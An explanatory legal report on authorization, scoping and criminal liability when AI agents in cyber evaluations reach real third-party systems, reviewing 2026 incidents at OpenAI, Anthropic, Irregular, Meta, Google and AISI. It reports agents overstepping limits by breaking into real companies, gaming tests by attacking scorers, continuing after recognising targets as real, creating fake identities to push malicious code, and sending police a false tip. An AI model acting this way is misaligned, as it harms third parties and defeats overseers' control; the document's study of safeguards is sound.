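# Legal authorization and disclosure duties when AI cyber assessments touch real systems

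## How do AI cyber assessments come to touch real systems?

An AI cyber assessment tests an AI model's hacking ability. The evaluator (whoever runs the test) gives the model tools on a computer, sets it a problem that a human hacker might face, and records how far it gets. A model that acts through tools is called an agent, and an agent being assessed is called a test agent. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Governments use them to judge how much the model would help criminals or hostile states.

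Most assessments run on machines the evaluator sets up for the purpose. During 2026, however, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered systems belonging to organizations outside the test. Agents being tested at a British government institute tried to trick the maintainers of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Under hacking laws, the legality of entering a system generally depends on permission, which nobody had requested in these cases.

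### What an assessment looks like, and who runs one

A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which human security specialists also use for practice. The evaluator hides secret text, the flag, on another machine in a fictional company's network and tells the agent to break in and fetch it, usually without prescribing a method. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network on which the agent has to work through many steps. Benchmarks are fixed collections of tasks, scored the same way so that evaluators can compare models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its cyber assessments in February 2025 with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and has added others since, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

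Developers run many of these tests themselves. They also hire outside firms, which offer more varied scenarios and a degree of independence. Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States, does this work for several of the largest developers, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Governments have their own testing bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These bodies can draw on the security services. When CAISI's predecessor tested OpenAI's o1 model, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Independent organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities and risks, also examine models.

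Evaluators often switch off some of a model's safeguards before a test. The public version of a model usually runs behind classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Evaluators remove these filters because otherwise the test would measure the filters as much as the model. The agent then carries out attacks without the controls that would normally stop it from attacking the wrong target. Evaluators also try to make their fictional targets look real, because they learn little about real attacks from an unrealistic test. Anthropic points out that an agent that reaches a real system therefore has no clear sign that it has left the exercise.

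### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. It may be in a program's code or in how someone set the program up, as with a weak password. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to repair it. Those people are the vendor, if a company makes the software, or the maintainers, who in open-source projects may be a handful of volunteers.

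Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a zero-day reports it privately to the vendor or maintainer first and publishes it later, by an agreed or announced date. The delay gives the recipient time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.

Authorization is permission for access from someone entitled to give it. Usually that is the operator, the organization that runs the system. The scope of an authorization is the systems, methods, times, and data it covers. The same command sent to the same server can be paid security work or a crime, depending on whether the operator agreed to it. An evaluator can authorize an agent to attack only the evaluator's own machines, whatever it writes in the agent's instructions.

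### Three kinds of contact

In a consented test of a live target, the operator of a system in real use agrees to let an evaluator point an agent at it. Security firms have sold the human version of this service, the penetration test, for decades. Most of the legal work comes before the test starts. The parties have to establish who can consent when a company's website runs on another company's cloud, and write down what the agent may touch. The scope matters more than it does with a human tester because an agent works faster. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that could not reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others looking for an alternative.

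An evaluator can also install a copy of a widely used program on its own machines and have the agent look for flaws in it. Anthropic uses two benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, to measure how well models find new vulnerabilities. Testing a local copy involves no one else's system, which removes most of the question of unauthorized access, although the software's license may still restrict what its users can do. But any zero-day the agent finds also exists in the copies other people run, so the evaluator must work out whom to tell, how long to stay silent, whether a government has a claim to the information, and whether it may send the exploit abroad.

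Unplanned contact occurs when a test agent accesses a real system that the evaluator did not intend it to reach. There is no permission whose scope needs interpreting, so the legal questions are whether anyone commits a crime when no human intended the break-in, who pays for the damage, and whom the evaluator must notify.

A single assessment can first raise a disclosure problem and then lead to a break-in. In June 2026, agents in an OpenAI assessment found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy, so at that point the agents had touched only OpenAI's system. The company reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. Within days, agents used other unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and enter systems that OpenAI did not own. JFrog's notes on a later release list eight vulnerabilities credited to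 OpenAI staff, according to software developer Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

### The cases of 2026

Most public information about these cases comes from the organizations whose tests went wrong. The main accounts are OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's July 30 post, AISI's *Incident Report*, and an August 4 post in which OpenAI (2026) described outside evaluators' tests of its models. The facts below about Meta and Google come from press statements that Willison quotes.

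Outside researchers have also examined the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They were not paid for the assessment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope.

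The table gives the points most likely to matter in law. A dash marks a point that the quoted press statements leave open.

| Case | Instructions to the agent | Network and safeguards | What the agents reached | Discovery | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Exploit an assigned program and retrieve a flag | OpenAI's own, intended to be sealed; classifiers and other production safeguards off | Hugging Face production servers, credentials, private code and data; accounts and systems of other third parties | Hugging Face disclosed an incident on July 16; OpenAI had an alert on July 19 and found the link on July 20 | OpenAI |
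| Anthropic with Irregular, from April | Capture the flag; "no internet access"; no limit on where to look | Irregular's environment, open by mistake; classifiers and usual misuse monitoring off | Systems of three organizations; a malicious package also ran on 15 machines | Anthropic's review of its records, July 23–24 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI with Irregular, disclosed in August | Capture the flag; "no internet access" | Irregular's environment, open by mistake; reduced safeguards | One real website, and credentials for operating it | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | OpenAI |
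| Meta with Irregular, disclosed in August | — | Irregular's environment, open by mistake | Another company's systems | Meta confirmed it on August 5 | Willison |
| Google with Irregular, May | — | Irregular ran the test | Protected systems at three companies | Google knew in July and confirmed it on September 18 | Willison |
| AISI, July 25–28 | Attack the named test networks; some systems off limits; no rules for using the internet | AISI's own, with internet access on by design; classifiers off | GitHub, an open-source project and its maintainers, and other online services | AISI's security monitoring, July 28 | AISI |

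Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, the Anthropic and Meta tests had an accidental connection, and AISI left the connection open on purpose. The distinction matters legally because it bears on what each evaluator knew about the risk when it started the test. Martin thought the cases shared one failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

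### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an assessment in which each agent has to exploit a vulnerability in an assigned program. It was not testing Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and it had cut the agents off from the internet except for controlled access to software packages. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other during the attack.

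After reaching the internet on July 8, agents looked for material related to their tasks. They found publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to gain further access. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's production server processes, took full control of at least one machine, obtained production credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied platform users' private data.

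The agents also lacked permission from parties other than Hugging Face. They stored credentials and attack code in an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's own platform had not been breached. A lawyer would have to treat these parties separately, because the owner of a leaked password, the customer who left an application open and the platform hosting it have different complaints, and some may have none.

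An internal OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server. They took it offline and fixed the problems they had identified. OpenAI restarted its cyber assessments on July 7, one day before agents got out again. The company writes that the leaders responsible for the response did not then understand how extensively the agents were communicating with one another. It also concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. A court deciding what OpenAI could have foreseen would probably give more weight to this sequence than to any description of how sophisticated the attack was.

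OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the version in use in late August, which OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so the version available in July might have done worse.

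OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI (2026) made its first public disclosure on July 21.

Published figures for how long the attack lasted differ, largely because writers count different things. Willison says it lasted five days, from July 8 to July 13. OpenAI's technical report dates the first internet access to July 8, the discovery of the credentials to July 10, and the compromise of production systems to July 11–13. The break-in itself therefore lasted about three days.

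The number of agents involved also depends on what is counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures cover July 7 to 13, a period Greenblatt (2026) notes was chosen by OpenAI. Other accounts, such as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), give a figure of 17,600 "agent actions", which are counted separately from messages. Neither the 70,000 nor the 17,600 shows how many times an agent entered a system without permission, which is closer to what a prosecutor or claimant would want to know.

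The two August accounts also emphasize different motives. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. In both accounts, agents took other people's data to improve a test score.

### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, stopped all its cyber assessments the same day, and reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. All six involved an environment that Irregular had supplied.

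In four of the runs, the fictional company Irregular had chosen as the target shared its name with a real internet domain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one, and broke in. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to enter more of the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model broke into one company's web application after it could not reach its assigned target.

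The models behaved differently when they encountered signs that the targets were real. The internal research model stopped. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four runs and continued anyway. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because its instructions had wrongly stated that there was no internet access. That explanation is reasonable for much of the record, but it fits the four Opus runs least well, and Anthropic judged that those runs did the most serious damage.

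The instructions also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag, and this defect may interest a lawyer more than the other. Anthropic relied on a network barrier to define the scope of the attack, so when the barrier turned out not to exist, the agent had no written scope to follow. Anthropic now thinks that clearly stating which systems were in and out of bounds would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

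OpenAI's case at Irregular closely resembles the Opus 4.7 runs. In both, the agent's instructions ruled out internet access, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Neither company has said whether the domain was the same. If it was, two developers' models broke into the same operator's website because of one badly chosen name.

Meta said that its Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability at another company after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Google's Gemini entered systems at three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal*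 asked. Its position was that they had caused no harm and did not warrant public disclosure.

Responsibility for these cases is hard to divide. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and accepts that either company could have caught it by checking the network beforehand or watching the logs. Irregular says, in a statement quoted by Semafor, that no model escaped and that no issues remain open.

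The total number of incidents is unclear. The Record noted that Irregular did not give a total when it published findings from its internal investigation. The victims may not be able to supply one either, since neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Alexander Martin, a journalist at The Record, asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch, but none of the companies answered.

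### AISI's open connection

AISI's case differs from all of these because the institute knew its agents were online. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people, organizations or services. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

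In the most serious sequence of events, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, where many developers keep their software. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and messaged the project's maintainers. A human maintainer refused the change. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour the team stopped the runs and isolated the machines involved. AISI told OpenAI on August 3.

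These agents had a written scope. According to OpenAI, their instructions identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had not told them how they could use the internet. AISI has also acknowledged that errors in some task instructions led agents to conclude, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. It cautions that these errors cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

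AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and has found no resulting real-world harm, but its agents may still have entered someone's computer. A diagram from its technical paper, reproduced by Willison, shows that a suspicious member of the public ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly had access to that environment. The isolation prevented damage. However, most hacking laws treat unauthorized access separately from harm, so even brief access to a stranger's machine can raise a legal question when no harm results.

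### Contact outside cyber assessments

Some of the incidents that came to light in autumn began in other kinds of work. According to reports that Willison summarizes, OpenAI agents doing web research used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages, and OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced it had found OpenAI agents editing its wikis and trying unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts.

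The breach of Australia's Medicare portal also involved OpenAI. Willison quotes Victoria Kim's report from the Australian parliament, in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said staff could now intervene immediately and stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not. His remark suggests the breach occurred during a training run, which would place it outside the definition of an assessment, though the operator of a government health system has little reason to care about the difference.

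Anthropic made a further disclosure on October 9, after widening its review to tests that deliberately allowed internet access. It had found no other case as severe as those it reported in the summer, according to the passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). It had found agents using government websites in ways nobody intended. One model had submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while TGCOM24's *Anthropic* report, which relays the *Washington Post*, gives the months without a year. On July 18, another agent sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

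According to the State Department, the applications were incomplete, officials did not process them, and the model never hacked the department's systems. This account is milder than the headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, which makes the incident sound like the summer's intrusions. At least one other case came closer to unauthorized access. An agent exploited a design flaw in a state government's website to obtain public records without paying the state's usual fee. Anyone could visit the site, so the legal question is whether permission to use a public website extends to bypassing its payment page.

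## Who can consent to a live test, and how is the consent scoped?

The operator of a system can usually consent to a test of it, but few organizations operate everything their systems depend on. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether an AI agent could break into its patient records. It rents servers from a cloud company, uses records software that another company wrote, sends its bills through an outside supplier, and stores the data of thousands of people who know nothing about the test. The hospital's director can authorize only part of such a test.

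### Whose permission the hospital needs

The evaluator has to find out who runs each part of the system. If the hospital has installed the records software on servers it controls, it can consent to an attack on that copy, subject to the software license. If the software company runs the software on its own servers and hospital staff log in over the internet, the company is the operator and the hospital is only a customer. Tests at two hospitals that use the same product may therefore need signatures from different parties.

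The customer controls what it installs on a rented cloud server, while the cloud company controls the hardware, the network and the surrounding services. Microsoft lets customers of Azure, its cloud platform, test resources they own without notifying it first. Outside testers need explicit written authorization from the resource owner, which the service agreement should record before testing begins. Microsoft does not grant that authorization on the customer's behalf. An outside tester working on the hospital's Azure resources therefore needs the hospital's signature and must also follow Microsoft's rules.

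Those rules limit what the hospital can allow a tester to do. Microsoft prohibits testers from accessing other customers' systems or data without explicit permission, and from using credentials "that are not your own", no matter how the testers got them. The rules also don't cover LinkedIn, GitHub or Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft owns but which have their own procedures for testers. If an agent finds a programmer's GitHub password on an Azure server, Azure's terms don't authorize the agent to use it.

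Amazon Web Services (AWS) has similar rules. Customers need no approval to run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts, but they may not test AWS's own services or infrastructure outside those accounts. AWS also asks customers to submit a request for other "simulated events", which include red-team exercises (simulated attacks on an organization), malware testing and capture-the-flag events. An AI assessment made up of capture-the-flag challenges on rented AWS servers would seem to count as a simulated event, even if every target belonged to the evaluator.

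For some services, customers cannot authorize a penetration test. AWS does not allow customers to run one on its contact-center product, according to AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*. It does allow load tests, which send heavy traffic to see whether a service copes, but only at night, with an emergency contact on call and AWS's written approval. Even with approval, customers are responsible for damage to AWS, its other customers and outsiders. Terms also differ by country. For Azure in China, Microsoft asks for test requests at least seven days in advance.

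A tester doesn't need permission from the hospital's patients to enter its machines, because the patients don't operate any of these systems. Their privacy rights still apply to whatever the agent reads or copies. In the EU and the UK, an outside firm that handles personal data for an operator generally needs a written contract setting out what it may do with the data. US health privacy law usually requires a similar agreement before a contractor handles patient records.

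### Putting the consent in writing

The parties normally start with an authorization letter, which is short enough for a tester to show to a police officer or a worried network administrator. It names the person giving permission, the organization that person represents, the tester, the systems and the dates. The evaluator should check that the signatory has authority over those systems. A hospital's IT manager may be able to approve an attack on its website but not on its infusion pumps. For an AI test, the letter should also disclose that an autonomous agent will choose and carry out the attacks, and whether the developer has removed any of the model's safeguards. Otherwise, an operator that thought it was hiring a person could reasonably argue that it never agreed to such a test.

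The details go into a longer document, the rules of engagement. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) includes a template. Under NIST's approach, the test team can carry out any activity described in the agreed rules without asking for permission each time. Anything the rules leave out needs a separate decision. This matters for an agent, which may take hundreds of actions before anyone could answer a question.

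The target list identifies the systems the tester may attack, usually by network address, domain name or application. NIST's template also calls for a list of systems that are off limits, because a system may be too fragile to test or belong to someone else. Network addresses need checking shortly before the test starts, since a cloud company can reassign one to another customer. Domain names are also risky because they can clash, as they did at Irregular.

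The test window sets the dates and hours of testing. A hospital might allow the agent to test its admissions system only at night, when a failure would affect fewer people. The window also helps defenders distinguish the test from a real attack, if the tester tells someone which addresses its traffic will come from.

Data-handling terms cover what the tester may open, copy and keep. A tester can often prove that a database is exposed by reading one record, or by counting the records without reading any. If the tester is an AI agent, the terms also need to cover the model's logs, because every file the agent opens becomes part of the model's input. Patient data may therefore end up with the company that hosts the model as well as with the evaluator.

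The emergency contact must be able to make decisions whenever the agent is working. Either side should use that contact when a stop condition occurs, typically a service failure, signs of a real intruder, access to an unlisted system, or the discovery of especially sensitive data. Under NIST's template, the parties agree on how to resume the test as well as how to halt it, which avoids an argument about whether the original permission still applies after an interruption.

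The EU has gone further for banks and other financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulators select firms that must undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Testers use the methods of real criminal or state groups against live production systems, within a scope that regulators validate. Much of the method comes from TIBER-EU, the framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks developed for such tests. A small control team inside the firm manages the test's risks, while the firm's ordinary defenders do not know about it.

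DORA also addresses systems with several owners. A financial firm must ensure that any technology supplier within the test's scope takes part, and its contracts for critical or important functions must oblige suppliers to cooperate. If a test could harm a supplier's other customers, the supplier can arrange a pooled test for several financial firms and contract directly with the tester. The hospital in the example has no such legal means of making its billing supplier cooperate and would have to negotiate for one.

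AI testers have less practice with this paperwork. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, when a conventional team agrees its scope. Many of the teams in those papers were testing AI models rather than other people's networks, so they had less need for that stage. But people who learned to test that way may not think to ask for a target list when they connect a model to a live network.

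### When the tester is an agent

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks under similar rules. The agreed scope covered 12 subnets (blocks of network addresses) with about 8,000 machines. The main AI system, ARTEMIS, had a supervisor model that delegated work to other agents.

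The human testers reviewed the university's vulnerability disclosure policy, received instructions by video call and could ask questions. If an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to produce useful results, they had to pause and request permission. An agent gets its scope as text in a prompt that it reads before it starts. In ARTEMIS, a separate module wrote new instructions for each subordinate agent, and the system periodically summarized its progress, cleared its working memory and carried on. A restriction can be lost or change meaning each time the text is rewritten or summarized. An evaluator reviewing scope therefore needs to check the instructions that subordinate agents received, as well as those the evaluator wrote.

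Agents are harder to supervise when they work quickly and in parallel. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours and had as many as eight subordinate agents working at once. A person watching one agent may be able to read a command before it runs, but a person watching eight is mostly reading about what has already happened. An evaluator can slow the agents down, limit how many run together, or require approval before certain actions, such as using a newly found password. Each of these limits makes the test less like an attack by an unrestrained agent, so the parties have to decide how much realism to give up to protect a system that people are using.

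Agents also follow connections to third parties. A company's web page may load code from elsewhere, its server may connect to a supplier, and an error message may lead the agent to search online for a known flaw. ARTEMIS used a web search tool to look up weaknesses in a product it had found on the network. A rule that only lists attack targets does not cover such searches, because looking something up on a website is not attacking it. The rules of engagement need a separate provision for ordinary internet use, which AISI's instructions lacked.

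### Instructions and barriers

The ARTEMIS prompt listed the permitted address ranges and prohibited the agent from accessing or testing anything else. It restricted the supplied login to those ranges, required the agent to keep all its material on one machine, and barred it from triggering flaws that would disrupt normal use. Lin and colleagues reproduce the full prompt, so readers can check the agent's initial instructions.

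However, telling the model in its prompt to stay within scope doesn't ensure that it will. The evaluator can enforce the scope by routing the agent's traffic through a firewall that rejects connections to any address not on the target list. The firewall blocks these connections whether the agent has misunderstood its instructions, forgotten them or prioritized something else.

That difference affects what an evaluator can prove afterwards. A saved prompt shows that the evaluator considered scope and communicated it, but not that the evaluator had good reason to expect compliance. Since the summer of 2026, few evaluators could claim not to know that agents sometimes cross stated limits. Firewall settings, a record of a test done before the agent started, and logs of rejected connections show that someone took precautions that didn't depend on the agent's behavior. Courts have not settled how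 much care the law requires here, but an evaluator with only a prompt would have little evidence of care.

A firewall alone is not enough either. It can't specify which passwords the agent may use on a permitted machine, and it may not distinguish a harmless query from one that deletes a table. Permitted machines can also provide a route out, as OpenAI's package server did, and the barrier may be missing, as it was at Irregular. Evaluators need both written limits and a firewall, and before each run they need to check that the addresses in the prompt match those in the firewall.

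### How the university supervised its test

Lin and colleagues relied mainly on human monitors. A member of the research team followed each agent's actions throughout its session, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network's logs for trouble. The research team's monitors were computer science students with security experience whom the IT department had trained for the study. They could end a session by killing the agent's process, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting that machine's network connection. Having three methods matters because an agent with control of a machine might interfere with one of them, or a process might fail to stop.

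The monitors had a written standard for deciding when to intervene. Contact with any system outside the listed subnets was out of scope, including other university systems and those of outside vendors and cloud providers. Unsafe actions included phishing attempts and anything that could cause outages, lock people out of their accounts or permanently damage data. These definitions let a student monitor stop an agent without first debating whether the university might have agreed to its actions.

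The university's disclosure policy, a form of standing public permission that many organizations publish, legally protected the testers. Working closely with the IT department gave the test a defined scope and people on call. IT staff also manually approved some actions that the university's defenses would otherwise have blocked. This arrangement protected the network but made the test less realistic, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

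The researchers observed no out-of-scope or unsafe activity. This is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of runs with 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable than the models involved in the 2026 incidents. The study also doesn't list a firewall that blocked all out-of-scope addresses among its safeguards. Without one, a monitor could have stopped an agent that went out of scope only after noticing, and a short connection might have finished by then.

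The study also shows that a test can expose the personal data of people who never agreed to it. One professional found an open directory that exposed 27,000 users, and a page that let anyone list the department's students and staff, including their home addresses. The researchers obtained informed consent from the human testers, whose screens they recorded. The data-handling rules protected the people in the directory, as did the university fixing the flaws before the researchers published.

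### Proof of authorization as a condition of access

An outside evaluator may also need permission from the company that makes the model, because the public versions of leading models block much offensive work. These blocks don't reliably separate authorized tests from crimes. In the university study, the coding tool Claude Code refused the task, but the same Claude model did not refuse when run through ARTEMIS. The model had no way to check whether the university had agreed, and its response depended on how the software around it presented the request.

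Developers have responded by checking who the tester is. CNA reported that Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program on October 6, 2026, merging it with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organizations access to its strongest cyber models. Approved users get fewer automatic blocks, depending on their tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that in Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage attacks, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt without approval and none with middle-tier approval.

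The requirements below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Evidence about the tester and its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Verified identity and a description of the security work |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, building exploits | Organizations, with up to 75 users | In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; testing firms show accreditation or a comparable record |
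| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 users | Proof that the applicant is authorized to test such systems; Anthropic reviews it with the US government |

Red Team and Specialized applicants must also attest that they have outbound network controls, so Anthropic does not rely on prompts alone to keep its customers' agents within bounds. The hospital would need to look closely at who applies, because a testing firm it hires must have its own approval plus a separate one for client work. An earlier version of the page limits such managed services to code and systems that the client "owns or operates". According to Anthropic, the hospital's billing supplier would not meet that condition.

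OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work, and OpenAI describes the Red tier as covering authorized penetration testing, red-teaming and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Daybreak users may test only systems they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test, and OpenAI warns that its approval doesn't authorize activity on anyone else's systems. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse also covers actions that exceed the permission a tester was given, so a tester who exceeds an operator's scope can break OpenAI's rules as well as the operator's.

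Both programs vet the tester more than the individual test. Anthropic requests a general confirmation of how a team works, and neither company's published requirements include a signed letter for every target. OpenAI instead requires business customers to guarantee that their applications are accurate and to cover third-party claims if they misuse the access, though some government bodies are exempt from covering claims. Even if a developer has vetted a testing firm, the firm's membership can't show that a particular hospital agreed to a particular attack. These programs would also have done little to prevent the summer's incidents, because the developers and AISI were running those assessments with safeguards already reduced.

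### The billing supplier's password

Suppose the hospital signs a letter authorizing a test of its records system and its billing server, both of which it operates. The rules of engagement let the agent use passwords it finds, but only on listed machines. The agent finds a file on the billing server containing a username and password for the supplier's payment portal. The supplier runs the portal, which isn't on the list.

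The agent may record where the file is and which account it concerns, but it may not log in, even once to check whether the password works. The hospital could allow the agent to read the file because the hospital operates the server. Only the supplier can consent to a test of the portal, and a login attempt would send the password to the portal without that consent.

The evaluator would need the supplier's written agreement before using the hospital's account to enter the portal, even if the account belongs to the hospital. The supplier provided the account for sending bills, and its terms may prohibit sharing the password or using the account for security tests.

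The answer could change if the password instead let the supplier's technicians into the hospital's billing server. That server is on the list, and the hospital has allowed the use of found passwords there. But the login belongs to the supplier's staff, and if the server is on Azure, Microsoft's ban on using other people's credentials may still apply. The agent should wait until the evaluator has checked the hosting terms and obtained a specific answer from the hospital and the supplier.

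In the original case, the evaluator should pause the agent and call the emergency contact. The hospital can then ask the supplier to change the password. The evaluator should keep the password out of the report and limit who can read the agent's logs, which will probably contain the full password.

Before resuming, the evaluator has to deal with the connection between the two companies. The hospital can't block the billing server from reaching the portal's address without stopping real bills, but an agent that controls the server could use the same connection. Unless the hospital can separate the agent's traffic from the server's ordinary traffic, the evaluator should take the billing server out of scope and continue with the records system.

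If the hospital wants to know how far an attacker could get with the password, it can ask the supplier to sign an amendment adding the portal to the target list, with its own test window, emergency contact and stop conditions. If the supplier refuses, the evaluator can report the exposed password as a finding without determining what it gives access to.

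## Is it a federal crime in the United States when a test agent breaks in?

In most of the cases disclosed so far, the break-in was probably not a federal crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. 1030), punishes people who access computers intentionally, and no public account of the 2026 cases identifies a person who meant the agents to enter a stranger's system. But no court has decided the question, and an evaluator's legal position gets weaker as it learns more about what its agents tend to do.

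### What the Act prohibits

The offense that fits most break-ins is in subsection (a)(2). It applies when a person intentionally accesses a computer, without authorization or in excess of authorized access, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Act covers federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014), so almost any computer an agent can reach online counts as protected.

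A person acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to use the computer at all. A person "exceeds authorized access" if they are allowed to use the computer but obtain or alter information that they aren't entitled to. In the hospital example, an agent that logged in to the supplier's payment portal would be acting without authorization. If the hospital had let the agent onto its billing server but closed off one folder, the agent would exceed authorized access by opening that folder.

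Subsection (a)(5) adds three offenses involving damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

| Offense | What the person does | Mental state required for the damage | Usual maximum sentence, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmits a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
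| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization | None, but there must be loss as well as damage | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published ran on 15 machines, so a single mistake in an assessment could meet the ten-computer threshold if running the package counted as damage.

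### The exception for police and intelligence agencies

Subsection (f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. CAISI is neither kind of agency, since it belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Someone could call its tests protective, but the exception also depends on who carries out the activity.

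AISI is further from qualifying because it belongs to a foreign government and the exception covers only American agencies. AISI and its staff would have to rely on other protection, such as any immunity American courts would give a foreign government's officials.

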